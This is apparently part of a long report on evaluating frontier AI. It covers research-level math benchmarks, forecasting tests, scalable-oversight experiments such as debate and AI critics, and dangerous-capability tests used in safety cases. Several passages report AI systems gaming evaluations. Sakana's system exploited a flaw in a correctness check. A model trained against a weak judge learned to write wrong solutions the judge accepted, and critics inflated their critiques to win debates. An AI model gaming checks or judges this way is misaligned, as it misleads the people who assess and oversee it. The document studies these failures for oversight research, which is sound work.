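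Google DeepMind's research agent, Aletheia, offered solutions to six of the ten problems. In *Aletheia tackles FirstProof autonomously*, Feng, Jung and colleagues (2026) asked at least two mathematicians about each solution, and the majority accepted each one. The mathematicians disagreed only about problem 8, on smoothing a surface made of flat pieces. Three specialists approved that solution before the deadline, but a mathematician inside Google had doubts, so the team asked more people. Five of the seven mathematicians consulted eventually accepted it. None found an error, but they disagreed about whether the argument was detailed enough to be publishable after minor revisions.

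Together the two companies' solutions covered eight of the ten problems. Publicly available models solved only two in the organisers' own tests, and a proof nearly identical to one of those two solutions already existed. Scientific American's *As AI keeps improving, mathematicians struggle to foretell their own future* reports that outside groups, some using several models that checked one another, solved only one more.

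The companies may have had better models, but they also ran their own tests. OpenAI's staff sometimes suggested that the model retry a promising strategy, and for some problems they chose the best of several attempts. Aletheia worked without human help, but Feng and colleagues ran two versions of it. One version solved four problems and the other solved five, and the team reached six by choosing the better solution to each problem.

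Moskowitz reports in *First Proof’s second batch of math problems test AI* that the organisers found some of the solutions nearly impossible to check. Nobody recorded how many hours the checking took. Daniel Litt, a mathematician at the University of Toronto, told Scientific American that the models had also produced "thousands and thousands of pages of garbage".

A mistake by one version of Aletheia on problem 7 shows how hard this reading can be. Its proof used a rule for counting features of a shape without establishing that the shape met the finiteness condition the rule requires. *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (2026) found that GPT-5.4 had difficulty constructing a precise refutation of this kind of error, because explicit counterexamples are hard to find online.

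### Referees and negative marks

In June, Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues ran every system themselves on a second batch of ten problems and recruited 30 expert referees (*First Proof Second Batch*, 2026). The referees met for two days to judge 39 anonymous solutions, with two or three people on each. A solution passed if it needed at most minor revisions. If it contained a mathematical gap, the referee had to be confident that a specialist could fix it without anyone needing to review the correction. The meeting took up to 60 days of referees' time, or about a day and a half per solution.

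Expert readers can give credit for an answer that the question's author didn't have. Problem 3 concerns weights that add up to 1. Each weight counts with probability p, independently of the others, so the expected total is p. The task is to find the values of p for which the total is at least p with probability at least p, whatever the weights are. The contributors could prove this only for p up to 10⁻⁴⁶ and suspected that it might hold up to 1/3.

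ProofCouncil, a system that coordinates several models, missed the contributors' main idea but proved the inequality for p = 1/k, where k is any positive whole number, and for p = 2/k when k is at least 6. The second result seems to be new, and all three referees recommended minor revisions. A grader who only compared this solution with the official one could easily have marked it wrong.

The referees also complained that AI systems often spelled out routine steps and glossed over the hardest ones. In a third batch, in October, the organisers marked answers on a scale from −1 to 1, giving wrong proofs negative marks and blank answers zero. If a wrong proof loses as many marks as a correct one gains, a system should answer only when it is more than half sure. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) notes that this makes the burden of reading a wrong proof part of the evaluation. According to *Continual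 Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026), Anthropic's system, Siege, left five problems blank and solved three of the other five. However, most people will quote the number of correct solutions, which guessing can raise but never lower.

First Proof (2026) reports that ProofCouncil solved nine of the ten problems for $1,888 and GPT-6 Astra alone solved seven for $36. The table compares the batches. ProofCouncil's score for June comes from its developers' paper, *ProofCouncil* (2026).

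| | February | June | October |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who ran the systems | The entrants | First Proof | First Proof |
| Time allowed | About a week | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Longest official proof | About 5 pages | 8 pages | 12 pages |
| Formal grading | None | 30 referees, two days | 30 referees, two days |
| Best system | 6 (one disputed) | 6 | 9 |
| Solved by at least one system | About 8 | 7 | 10 |

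The problems differ from batch to batch, so the rise from six to nine doesn't measure progress exactly. With only ten problems, a system that solves seven could plausibly have a true success rate between 35% and 93%.

### Questions that nobody has answered

The First Proof problems came from people who had already solved them, at least in part. *UQ*, a benchmark that Nie, Liu and colleagues released in 2025, consists of 500 unanswered questions from the Stack Exchange question-and-answer sites. Language models screen the proposed answers, and people review those that pass.

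UQ calls these screening models "validators", a word this report has so far used for human experts. One kind looks for factual and logical mistakes. Another reconstructs the question from the answer and compares it with the original to catch replies that answer a different question. The validators can also repeat their checks and require a unanimous vote. The best model at launch passed the screen on 15% of the questions, and reviewers have confirmed that some of the passing answers are correct.

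When correct answers are rare, even good validators can pass more wrong answers than right ones. Suppose a model solves 10 of the 500 questions, and the validators pass all 10 correct answers along with 10% of the 490 wrong ones. Then 59 answers pass, and only about one in six is right. Reviewers have 59 answers to read instead of 500, but the pass rate of about 12% is six times the model's real success rate of 2%.

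If the answer is a concrete object, a program can check it. A Hadamard matrix, for example, is a square grid of +1s and −1s in which any two rows agree in exactly half of their places. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) lists one with 668 rows among the results of August 2026. That was the smallest size at which mathematicians expected a Hadamard matrix to exist but had never found one. A computer can check the grid in a moment by comparing all 222,778 pairs of rows.

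Epoch AI's *Open Problems* describes a set of unsolved problems, each with a program that checks proposed solutions. In July 2026, Epoch removed two problems because their programs might have failed to recognise correct solutions. Epoch adds a solution to its headline count only after a mathematician has confirmed it.

Epoch estimates that 10–40% of the problems have no solution of the required kind, so even a perfect model might score only 60%. The format also excludes most of mathematics, because solving an open problem usually requires a proof that something is true in every case, which a single object cannot provide.

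### Proofs that a computer checks

Mathematicians can write proofs in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. Its core program, the kernel, accepts a proof only if each step follows from the definitions, the axioms and the steps before it. The person who runs the check doesn't need to understand the proof, so this kind of grading should work no matter how far a model surpasses people.

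*FrontierMath Erdős*, by Adamczewski and Bloom, tests models on 68 conjectures associated with Paul Erdős, a 20th-century mathematician famous for posing problems. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website that collects these problems, chose them from 652 that were still open in August 2026. He wanted problems whose solutions would merit a paper in a high-level journal. A model has to prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean, which checks the proof automatically, and may spend up to $300 and 72 hours on each. GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68 (3%), and the four other models solved none.

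The model writes its proof in one sealed environment, and a checking program called Comparator examines it in another. Comparator rejects a proof if the model has altered the conjecture, redefined one of its terms, or used the placeholder that marks an unfinished step in Lean. The kernel could also contain a bug, and *Formal Conjectures* (2026) mentions an exploit that has since been fixed. But thousands of proofs depend on the same small program, so people have a strong reason to look for bugs.

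Lean can't check whether the formal statement expresses what the mathematician meant. Goldbach's conjecture, for instance, is that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes. If someone leaves out "greater than 2" when translating it into Lean, the number 2 becomes a counterexample, because the smallest sum of two primes is 4. A model could disprove that statement in a few lines, and Lean would correctly accept the proof, but Goldbach's conjecture would still be open.

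In an earlier project, Tsoukalas and colleagues ran an AI agent on 353 formal statements of Erdős problems. The agent resolved nine of the statements, which came from seven problems. Adamczewski and Bloom consider only four of the seven problems unambiguously resolved. For one of the other three, the answer depends on what "density" means. The agent disproved the claim for one meaning and proved it for a second, and the question is still open for a third.

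For their benchmark, Adamczewski and Bloom took 50 of the statements from an existing public library. AI translated most of the rest, and Bloom checked that each translation matched the original problem. Researchers have also tried to automate this check. *Turing Agent* (2026) describes a method that compares a new translation with a trusted one by trying to prove each from the other. If the attempt fails, the two may differ in meaning, or the search may have missed a proof. For a newly formalised problem, there may be no trusted translation to compare with.

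Formal grading can also underrate a model. An argument that would convince a mathematician may rely on a published theorem that Lean's library doesn't contain. The model then has to prove that theorem in Lean too, which may take more work than the new argument. Astra's 3% therefore measures mathematical ability and formalisation skill together, within a fixed budget.

### 722 manuscripts

In August 2026, OpenAI published results on ten open problems, each with a Lean certificate. In October it published 722 manuscripts written by an unreleased model, in 372 groups of related results. According to *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research*, the manuscripts name no human authors, and about half were unverified at release. The Next Web reports that many had Lean proofs and that OpenAI warned that the rest might contain errors.

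At the pace of the June meeting, refereeing 361 unverified manuscripts would take about 550 days of specialists' time, or nearly four working weeks for thirty referees. The work could take longer, because many of the manuscripts may be longer than the First Proof solutions and there are no official proofs to consult. Results in the same group may share an argument, which would save some work. The referees would also have to be specialists in the right fields, and they would have no human author to ask about a confusing step.

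Grading is slow even for much easier mathematics. In *QEDBENCH* (2026), a study of university-level proofs, 48 evaluators spent more than 1,000 hours grading.

OpenAI disclosed that the model had attempted about 4,000 problems. If each group of results corresponds to one problem, about 9% of the attempts produced a claimed solution. Announcements of mathematical breakthroughs usually omit the number of problems attempted. In a lecture quoted by Adamczewski and Bloom, Terence Tao said, "Successes are announced and failures are not." *Beyond Selected Breakthroughs* (2026) avoids this bias by testing models on a random sample of published conjectures.

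To check a proof written in Lean, a referee has to read only the statement and its definitions instead of the whole manuscript. The referee still has to decide whether the result is new or interesting. Without a formal proof, the number of results a model claims mainly measures how much it can write, and people have to read a fair sample to learn how many are correct.

### Forecasts and stopwatches

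A forecasting test uses questions about the future, such as next year's inflation rate, so nobody can leak the answers. The model gives probabilities, and the testers score them once the outcomes are known. They usually use the Brier score, (p − o)², where p is the forecast probability and o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 80% scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it doesn't.

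The score rewards honest probabilities, but luck has a large effect on it. Suppose each of a series of independent events has a 70% chance of happening. A forecaster who always gives 70% will beat one who always gives 80% by only 0.01 per question on average. It takes about 340 questions for that lead to reach twice its standard error. Testing on past events would be faster, but a model may have read about the outcomes in training.

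Evaluators can get a result more quickly when the task is to make a program run faster, because they can time the old and new versions on the same machine. No expert has to judge whether a new approach is good, and the scale has no obvious upper limit. Jaffe and Sherburn used computing time in a similar way to compare people with models.

The evaluator also has to check that the faster program still produces correct output. In February 2025, the Japanese company Sakana AI announced that its AI system had made some graphics-chip programs up to 100 times faster. Outsiders found that one of them was slower than the original, and the company acknowledged that its system had exploited a fault in the evaluation code to avoid the check for correct output. Like a weak test in a coding benchmark, the faulty check could let incorrect programs pass, and the false speed-ups looked like the system's best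 results.

### Answers that contradict one another

Testers can show that a model has made a mistake without knowing the right answer, if two of its answers can't both be right. Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr tested models this way in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (2023). One of their checks used sports records. Nobody knows what the men's 100-metre record will be in 2035, but it can't be slower than the record in 2030, barring a disqualification. If a model predicts 9.50 seconds for 2030 and 9.55 for 2035, at least one of the forecasts is wrong. GPT-4 made contradictory forecasts like these.

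Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues later turned contradictions into a score in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*. Suppose a model gives each of two rival candidates a 60% chance of winning an election. For each candidate, it should then be willing to pay 60 cents for a ticket that pays $1 if that candidate wins. Someone could sell it both tickets for $1.20 and never pay out more than $1. The guaranteed profit measures how inconsistent the forecasts are. More consistent forecasters also tended to have better Brier scores once the events resolved, so the check gives some early information about accuracy.

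A consistent model can still be wrong. A model that predicts the 100-metre record will never change again passes the sports check, but its prediction is very probably wrong. Developers could also train a model to avoid contradictions without making it more accurate, which would weaken the link between consistency and the Brier score. A contradiction proves that at least one answer is wrong but doesn't show which, and a model that passes has only avoided the kinds of contradiction that the testers checked for.

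### Few tasks, of unknown difficulty

Abouzaid and colleagues estimate that a typical mathematician might produce only a few suitable questions a year. The questions become public after one use, so each test needs new ones. Open problems are more plentiful, but models can solve so few of the important ones that the scores provide little information. Four of the five models tested on FrontierMath Erdős scored zero, although one of them may have been a step away from a proof. Astra's lead is also weak evidence that it is better than the others. If five equally good models had solved two problems between them, there would be a one-in-five chance that the same model had solved both.

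Scores on such a test can jump because one discovery may settle several tasks. Seven of the Erdős problems concern Sidon sets, which are sets of numbers in which no two pairs have the same sum, and one new idea might solve several of them. Three more tasks come from a single question: how many colours does it take to colour the plane so that no two points exactly one unit apart have the same colour? The answer is 5, 6 or 7 (unless the usual axioms leave it undecided), and each value has its own task. Proving one value disproves the other two, so a single discovery could add 4.4 percentage points, more than Astra's whole score.

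The time people spend on a problem is a poor guide to how well a model will do on it. In First Proof's second batch, Larry Guth's problem had taken him about two weeks at a third of his working time, and no system made substantial progress on it. Richard Schwartz's problem was a variant of one that had taken him about four years, on and off. Abouzaid and colleagues report that three systems solved the variant, all by adapting his published proof.

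Some problems are still open because few people have tried to solve them. Bloom says that many of the Erdős problems AI has solved were obscure and needed only small changes to well-known techniques. According to Epoch AI, he estimates that models had previously solved only three to five problems of the calibre he chose for the benchmark. Solving one of his chosen problems is therefore more meaningful, but the choice depends on one mathematician's judgement of difficulty.

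These tests also favour fields where answers can be checked quickly. Timing a program takes a second, but finding out whether a treatment plan was good could take ten years, and history and law have no equivalent of Lean. Mathematics has the same bias on a smaller scale, since a conjecture qualifies for FrontierMath Erdős only if someone can state it using definitions that are already in Lean's library or short enough to add. First Proof accepts a wider range of mathematics, but the people who contribute its problems have already decided what is worth proving. Nikhil Srivastava, one of its organisers, told Moskowitz about a colleague who had used AI to generate 100 research questions over a few months and got one really good one, which no program could have picked out.

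## Can people judge a model that knows more than they do?

A computer can check a formal proof or time a program, but it can't determine whether a diagnosis or a legal argument is right, and the specialists who could are scarce. Scalable oversight methods help a non-specialist reach the same verdict as a specialist, usually with help from AI models. If these methods worked well, a general physician could check a test question about a rare disease. Researchers developed most of them for training models, but deciding which answers to reward in training is much like grading answers in a benchmark.

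### Sandwiching

To test such a method, researchers need a task that a model does better than non-experts but worse than specialists. Ajeya Cotra proposed this design in 2021 and called it sandwiching, because the model's ability lies between those of the two groups. The non-experts use the model to do the task without help from the specialists, who then score the result. If it is as good as what the specialists would have achieved with the model, the method has made up for the missing expertise. GPQA was intended partly for such experiments.

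Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, mostly at Anthropic, ran a simplified version in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (2022). One group of people used a chatbot to answer 100 MMLU questions. Another group answered 100 questions about short stories, with five minutes for a story that normally takes 15 to 30 minutes to read.

| | MMLU | Stories |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57% | 49% |
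| Chatbot alone, with the best prompting | 66% | 67% |
| People with the chatbot | 75% | 77% |
| Combined vote of the people with the chatbot | 78% | 86% |
| Experts (published estimates) | 90% | 94% |

People using the chatbot did better than either people or the chatbot alone. They learned to trust its facts but not its long chains of reasoning. Some turned each answer option into a true-or-false question, asked each one in a new conversation, and looked for contradictions.

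The chatbot also made people too confident. Their average confidence on MMLU rose from 54% to 80%. On 84 questions their combined vote reached the maximum confidence of 99%, yet only 81% of those answers were right. The participants could do little to check a false statement that sounded plausible. *Confirmation bias* (2025), which describes two studies of people judging with AI help, likewise reports that it is hard to give useful help to judges who know that a system is usually, but not always, right.

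The experiment was easier than real oversight in one respect, because participants saw the correct answer after each question and could learn which tactics worked. It was also small, with only four people per task. Each group started with five, but Bowman and colleagues excluded one from each who had done far better than the others without help. This kept the participants' unaided performance below the model's, as the design requires.

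### When no expert stands above the model

Bowman's team used the published answer keys, which contained errors, in place of specialists. In *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026), non-experts work with a model on the requirements for a piece of software, and a human expert who took no part in the work evaluates the outcome.

An expert can score the experiment only while she knows more than the model. Suppose that non-experts using a new method accept a model's solution to a physics problem, and the specialist rejects it. If the specialist knows more than the model, the method has probably failed. But if the model knows more, the non-experts may be right, and the experiment can't show who is. The audits of physics benchmarks found many cases in which the expert's answer was wrong.

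Researchers therefore have to test a method where experts can still check the results and hope that it keeps working beyond that point. There is some evidence against this hope. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) summarises a 2025 study in which Engels and colleagues tested oversight in four games. Debate worked best for a given gap in ability between the overseer and the system being overseen, but every method worked less well as that system grew stronger.

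### Debate between two models

In 2018, Irving and colleagues proposed debate as a way to help the judge. Two equally capable models argue for opposite answers and point out faults in each other's case. The judge then picks a winner. The judge no longer has to find every mistake, because each debater has a reason to expose the other's. This works only if a false answer is harder to defend than to attack.

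In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), Khan, Hughes and colleagues used two-answer questions about science-fiction stories. The debaters could read the story but the judge couldn't. Each debater wrote up to 150 words per round for three rounds, and a program marked which of their quotations came from the story.

Human judges chose the right answer 88% of the time after a debate and 60% of the time without help. They scored 78% after consultancy, in which the judge questions a single model that argues for one answer, whether or not it is correct. Model judges scored 76% after a debate, 54% after consultancy and 48% alone. Judges were more accurate when the debaters were more persuasive, but less accurate when the consultants were.

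These gains are large, but the debaters may have helped mainly by finding evidence, since a genuine quotation can settle a question about a story. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) tested this with model judges on nine tasks, including mathematics, logic and GPQA. Debate beat consultancy on all of them. It also beat letting the judge answer alone when the judge couldn't see the source text. When the judge had the same information as the debaters, debate helped a little or not at all.

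Their study also shows that a weak judge can learn little from one fluent explanation. When the consultant could choose which answer to defend, judges were equally convinced whether it chose the right or the wrong one. They were much better at noticing a wrong choice when an opponent was present.

### Newer models as critics and judges

By 2026, debate could help even when nothing was hidden from the judge. Elasky and colleagues had one model write a program or solve a visual puzzle from ARC-AGI-2. A critic then agreed or disagreed with the answer, and a weaker model judged whether the answer was correct. For comparison, the first model also argued for its answer without a critic. A program can check the answers to both kinds of task, so the researchers knew when the judge was wrong.

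The table shows how many points debate added to the judge's macro-F1. Macro-F1 is the average of two scores out of 100, one for recognising correct answers and one for recognising wrong ones.

| Task | Debaters | Judge | Gain from debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | 14.0 (7.3 with a simpler prompt) |
| Programming | Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | −0.2 |
| Programming | gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | 1.4 |
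| Puzzles | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | 14.0 |
| Puzzles | Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.5 | 15.7 |

In the three successful pairings, judges accepted fewer wrong answers without rejecting many more correct ones. Most of the benefit came from the critic's first statement, and further rebuttals added nothing measurable. A benchmark maker could therefore skip the full debate and give a validator one independent critique.

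Elasky and colleagues attribute the difference between the pairings to two conditions. The critic has to be better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge has to check the critic's objections instead of accepting them on trust. The two unsuccessful pairings met neither condition, so the experiment can't show whether one would be enough. Five pairings are also too few to establish a general rule.

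The most recent evidence about human judges is weaker than its headline suggests. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) recruited 507 people to judge claims about little-known developments in science and technology. About half started with a false belief about the general topic, for example that supersonic aircraft had never existed. The debaters were two copies of Claude Opus 4.5.

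Reading a debate raised people's accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while consultancy left it roughly unchanged, at 51.3% before and 48.8% after. There were only two options, so random guessing would average 50%. After debate, 53 of 92 people answered correctly, compared with 39 of 80 after consultancy, and a gap of that size could easily arise by chance. The debate group also started lower, which left it more room to improve.

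Combining people's votes, weighted by their confidence, raised accuracy after the debates to 65.3%. Letting people discuss a debate with one another added nothing.

Debate helped some model judges and harmed others. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.8% to 90.4%, while Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. In a panel of seven copies of Claude Sonnet 4, members in the minority gave up a right answer 16.5% of the time but corrected a wrong one only 8.6% of the time. With a mixture of models, the figures were 11.1% and 27.8%. A benchmark maker who uses a panel to check answers should therefore mix the models, and should probably count their votes before any discussion.

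### Critics tested against known faults

A critique gives the judge a list of possible faults, with no opposing side to argue back. In a 2022 experiment by Saunders and colleagues, people who saw a model's critiques found about 50% more flaws in summaries than people who didn't. OpenAI then trained a model called CriticGPT to find bugs in code. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) reports that CriticGPT caught more bugs than paid human reviewers, and that human reviewers preferred its critiques to human ones in 63% of cases where the bugs had occurred naturally. CriticGPT sometimes reported bugs that didn't exist, but people working with it reported fewer of these than it did alone and caught about as many real bugs.

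To test critics properly, researchers need long solutions with faults that experts have already located. *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) provides five collections of these, covering medicine, mathematics, science, programming, law and Lojban, a constructed language. For the science collection, GPT-4 drafted wrong solutions to questions from GPQA-Diamond. Experts, most with PhDs, then made many of the mistakes harder to spot and recorded the step where each solution first went wrong. For law, surgery and Lojban, at least two experts marked every sentence of the arguments.

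The collections can be used to test separately whether a critic can tell if a solution is sound and whether it can identify the mistake in a flawed one. On science questions, GPT-4o kept up with the other leading models of early 2025 on the first test but fell well behind on the second. A critic that rejects a flawed solution for the wrong reason won't help a judge who checks its objection, because the judge will find no mistake where the critic pointed.

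Human experts also had trouble. Recchia and colleagues compared the models with individual clinicians on 222 medical questions, 160 of which GPT-4 had answered wrongly. The clinicians accepted 89 of those wrong answers. They judged 58% of all the answers correctly, while rejecting every answer would have scored 72%. On the second test, their description of the mistake matched the reference in only 34% of cases. Almost all the models did better than the clinicians on both tests.

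Programmers were much better at judging code. When they read an explanation of whether a program worked, they could tell whether the explanation's conclusion was right 92% of the time. But when an explanation reached the right conclusion by faulty reasoning, their description of the fault matched the reference description only 26% of the time. In some of the mismatches, the programmer may have found a different real fault or described the same fault differently. A Claude model decided which descriptions matched, which is another source of error.

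By early 2025, models had reached the level of the human experts on most of the collections, with Lojban the clear exception. The collections can still show whether a critic helps a weaker judge, but many of the faults in them came from models that the researchers had asked to make mistakes. A model trained to mislead judges might hide its errors better.

### Critics that learn to win

Training can make a model more convincing without making it more accurate. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model on competition-style mathematics, with a weaker model as the judge. In the simplest version, they rewarded the model whenever the judge accepted its solution. As training went on, the judge's approval kept rising but the share of correct solutions fell, because the model learned to write wrong solutions the judge would accept.

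In the debate version, the same model also played a critic and earned a reward when the judge rejected the solution. Accuracy on new problems peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without the critic and 77.3% when a program checked the answers against the answer key. More importantly, accuracy stayed near its peak instead of falling, which matters because without the right answers, nobody can tell when accuracy has peaked and stop training there.

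The critic could exploit the judge too. In early runs without a word limit, it wrote longer and longer critiques and won almost every time, whether or not the solution was correct. A limit of up to 150 words prevented this but left the critic less room to explain a subtle fault. When the researchers used an even weaker judge, another round of debate helped compensate. Elasky's team had found no such benefit from rebuttals, but its models had not been trained to debate.

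The researchers noticed these failures because they had the correct answers, which the model never saw in training. A developer who trained a critic for open-ended research, without such answers, would see it win more often and might think it was improving.

### Splitting a task into parts

People can also divide work into parts and check each one. A reader who can't judge a whole chemistry plan may still be able to confirm that a supplier sells each ingredient and that the quantities add up. In mathematics, people can mark each line of a solution. Recchia and colleagues describe a 2023 study by Lightman and colleagues in which people labelled 800,000 solution steps. A model trained on those labels solved 78% of a set of competition problems, substantially more than one trained only on whether final answers were right.

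Some parts of a task remain hard to judge even after it is split up. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) gives the example of deciding how much one experiment bears on whether a model is scheming. Experts may disagree about this, and a misjudgement could invalidate the whole conclusion. Splitting the task still helps if each part is easier to judge than the whole, but the paper leaves open how often this is true of difficult research.

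Small errors also accumulate. If a checker wrongly objects to 1% of correct steps, and these errors are independent, she has a 63% chance of objecting at least once to a correct solution of 100 steps. Someone then has to settle the objection.

Checkers who each review one part of an answer can also miss an error in how the parts fit together. In the CritPt problem about magnetic particles, for example, one checker could approve a formula written in one convention while another checker approves a calculation that uses the other convention. The combined answer would be wrong even though each part was right.

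### Is a flaw easier to find than an answer?

Debate and critique both rely on the idea that finding a flaw is easier than producing a correct answer, which is often true. A critic can disprove a claim about every case by showing the judge one counterexample. In the Humanity's Last Exam question about four stars, for example, a critic could point out that the official answer had an impossible sign without being able to derive the correct answer. Khan and colleagues found that models were more persuasive when they argued for the correct answer, and that this advantage grew with the models' skill.

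Debate is less convincing as a method when the arguments are long. A model might present a proof with several hundred plausible steps, one of them false, and its opponent might suspect a mistake without being able to locate it. Researchers call this an obfuscated argument. The judge then has to weigh a detailed case against a vague doubt. Newer forms of debate are designed to address this problem, but the support for them is so far mostly theoretical.

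A correct answer can also be hard to defend. Recchia and colleagues imagine a debater that has to predict the next word of a document. It may identify the most likely word from thousands of small patterns it can't explain, while another word is easier to defend. Training by debate would then favour the other word. The same could happen with a diagnosis that an experienced doctor recognises at sight.

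A critic that finds no flaw in an answer also provides weaker evidence than one that finds a real flaw. If a larger share of the answers are wrong, a larger share of those that pass the critic will be wrong too, as with the models that screen answers to UQ's unsolved questions. The critic's approval is therefore least reliable on the questions where people need the most help.

### From missing knowledge to unknown answers

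These experiments are most relevant to the shortage of validators when someone already has the knowledge the judge lacks. Khan's judges lacked access to a story, and Carro's participants lacked facts that a specialist could have looked up. A chemist checking a question from a neighbouring subfield is in a similar position. A critic can point her to the relevant paper or the unstated assumption, and she can check it herself. The modest results with Carro's participants suggest that she should do so rather than just pick the better argument.

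When a model's work goes beyond what any expert knows, there may be no paper to look up, so the successes with hidden texts are a poor guide. Elasky's experiments come closer to this situation, because the judge could see the whole problem and lacked only the ability to solve it. But the experiments used programs and puzzles whose answers a computer could check, and the researchers leave open whether the method would work for creative writing or designing experiments.

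The corrected answer keys offer a harder test. Researchers could give non-experts a benchmark question, the official answer that an audit later rejected, a model's answer, and a critique of each answer. They would also include questions whose official answers were right, and use only corrections that specialists made without seeing a model's answer. If the non-experts chose the right answers more often than the original reviewers did, the method would have outperformed the checking that benchmarks already get.

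Elasky and colleagues also recommend testing whether the critic spots wrong answers better than the judge does, and whether the judge really checks the critic's objections, before relying on either. Comparing how well they spot wrong answers requires questions with trustworthy answers. For research that no specialist can yet evaluate, those questions would have to come from easier work, where the critic may be more reliable than on the research itself.

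## What do labs rely on for safety decisions when a test no longer discriminates?

Developers also use tests to decide whether a model is safe to release. The simplest argument for safety is that the model lacks a dangerous ability. If it can't solve practical problems in a virology lab, for example, it can't give much help to someone who wants to misuse such a lab. This argument depends on a test that the model fails. Once every new model passes, the developer needs another reason to believe that the release is safe.

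A safety case is a developer's structured argument for that belief. In its July 2026 audit of SWE-bench Pro, OpenAI warned that flawed evaluations "can give a false understanding of capabilities, misrepresenting safety cases and affecting research priorities". Most of the faults that auditors have found lower a model's score, which on a test of dangerous abilities makes the model look safer than it is. If 30% of the items reject correct answers, a model that solves all the others scores 70%, and a developer whose danger threshold is 75% would clear the model.

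A test can stop supporting a safety case long before it saturates. It can show that a model lacks an ability only if the model scores below some threshold, usually the expert baseline, but it can still rank models above that threshold as long as their scores differ.

### Virologists and their peers' questions

Models overtook experts early on the Virology Capabilities Test, which SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, developed with the Center for AI Safety. According to the center's *AI Safety Newsletter #52*, PhD-level virologists wrote and validated the test's 322 questions about practical laboratory work, aiming for knowledge that is hard to find through a web search. Expert virologists averaged 22.1%, while OpenAI's o3 scored 43.8% and outscored 94% of them on questions from their own areas of expertise.

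*LLMs outperform experts on challenging biology benchmarks* (Justen, 2025) tested 27 models released between November 2022 and April 2025. The top score on the test's text-only questions rose more than fourfold over that period.

By late 2026, models that anyone can download were also outperforming the experts by a wide margin. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the American developer Reflection, compares Beam with 12 other open models on four biology tests from SecureBio.

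| Test | Text questions | Experts | Beam | Best model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology, 2026 version | 107 | 21.1% | 52% | 56.4% |
| Human pathogens | 100 | Median below 31% | 61% | 61% |
| Molecular biology | 200 | Median below 33% | 48.5% | 59.3% |
| Advanced biology research | 96 | Mean below 14% | 37.9% | 47.9% |

All 13 models beat the experts on the pathogen test, and the top five scored within one percentage point of each other. No model scored near 100% on any of these tests, so the tests might still distinguish a much stronger model. But labs can no longer use the pathogen test to show that any of the 13 knows less than an expert.

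The scoring rule makes the experts look weaker than they are. Each virology question lists four to ten statements, and a test-taker gets credit only for choosing every correct statement and no incorrect one. With seven statements, someone who judges each one correctly 80% of the time gets the whole question right about 21% of the time, if the mistakes are independent. At 91% accuracy per statement, that rises to 52%. The models' lead is real but may correspond to a modest difference in knowledge.

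A faulty answer key can't be the main reason for the experts' low scores, though it could contribute. The models match the key on about half of the questions, and they would rarely hit on a wrong combination of statements by accident.

### METR runs out of long tasks

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, measures ability by the length of the tasks a model can complete. It pays skilled professionals to attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and averages the times of those who succeed. It then has a model try each task six times and fits a curve that relates the model's success rate to the human time. The model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which the fitted success rate is 50%.

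METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns against reading a time horizon as the time a model can work alone. It also notes that the professionals know nothing about a task beforehand, so a "two-hour task" is one that would take a new hire two hours but might take someone familiar with the project much less.

To find where the curve crosses 50%, METR needs tasks that the model usually fails, but it has few. METR (2026) reported that 31 of the 228 tasks in its suite would take a person eight hours or more. It had measured human times for only five of those and relied on estimates for the rest. Measuring a 40-hour task takes a week of a professional's time, and if the person fails, METR has no completion time to use.

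METR estimated the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, at about 12 hours, but *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) points out that the confidence interval ran from 5 to 66 hours. The model had solved some of the hardest tasks in the suite, so there were few tasks left that could show the limit of its ability.

A simplified example shows how unstable the estimate becomes. Suppose a model solves 80% of four-hour tasks and 60% of 16-hour tasks. Extending the same curve on METR's logarithmic time scale gives a horizon of about 28 hours. If the model solves 70% of the 16-hour tasks instead, the horizon is about 141 hours. With 30 such tasks, solving three more is enough to cause that change.

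In May, METR reported a time horizon of at least 16 hours for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, and warned that its current tasks couldn't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. A developer who wants to show that a model can't do a week's work alone needs an upper limit on the model's horizon, which those tasks could no longer provide.

METR's tasks also had faults. In January, METR removed 15 of its original 170 tasks and changed the definitions of another 40, mostly because the instructions were confusing, the scoring was wrong or a model could easily cheat. These 55 tasks are 32% of the original set, close to the share of SWE-bench Pro that OpenAI judged broken.

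In November 2026, METR published results from a new suite with longer tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relays a report by The Information that models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon doubles every 3.6 months. At that rate, making its longest tasks ten times as long gains METR only about a year. The full title of METR's update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

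### Longer and more realistic exercises

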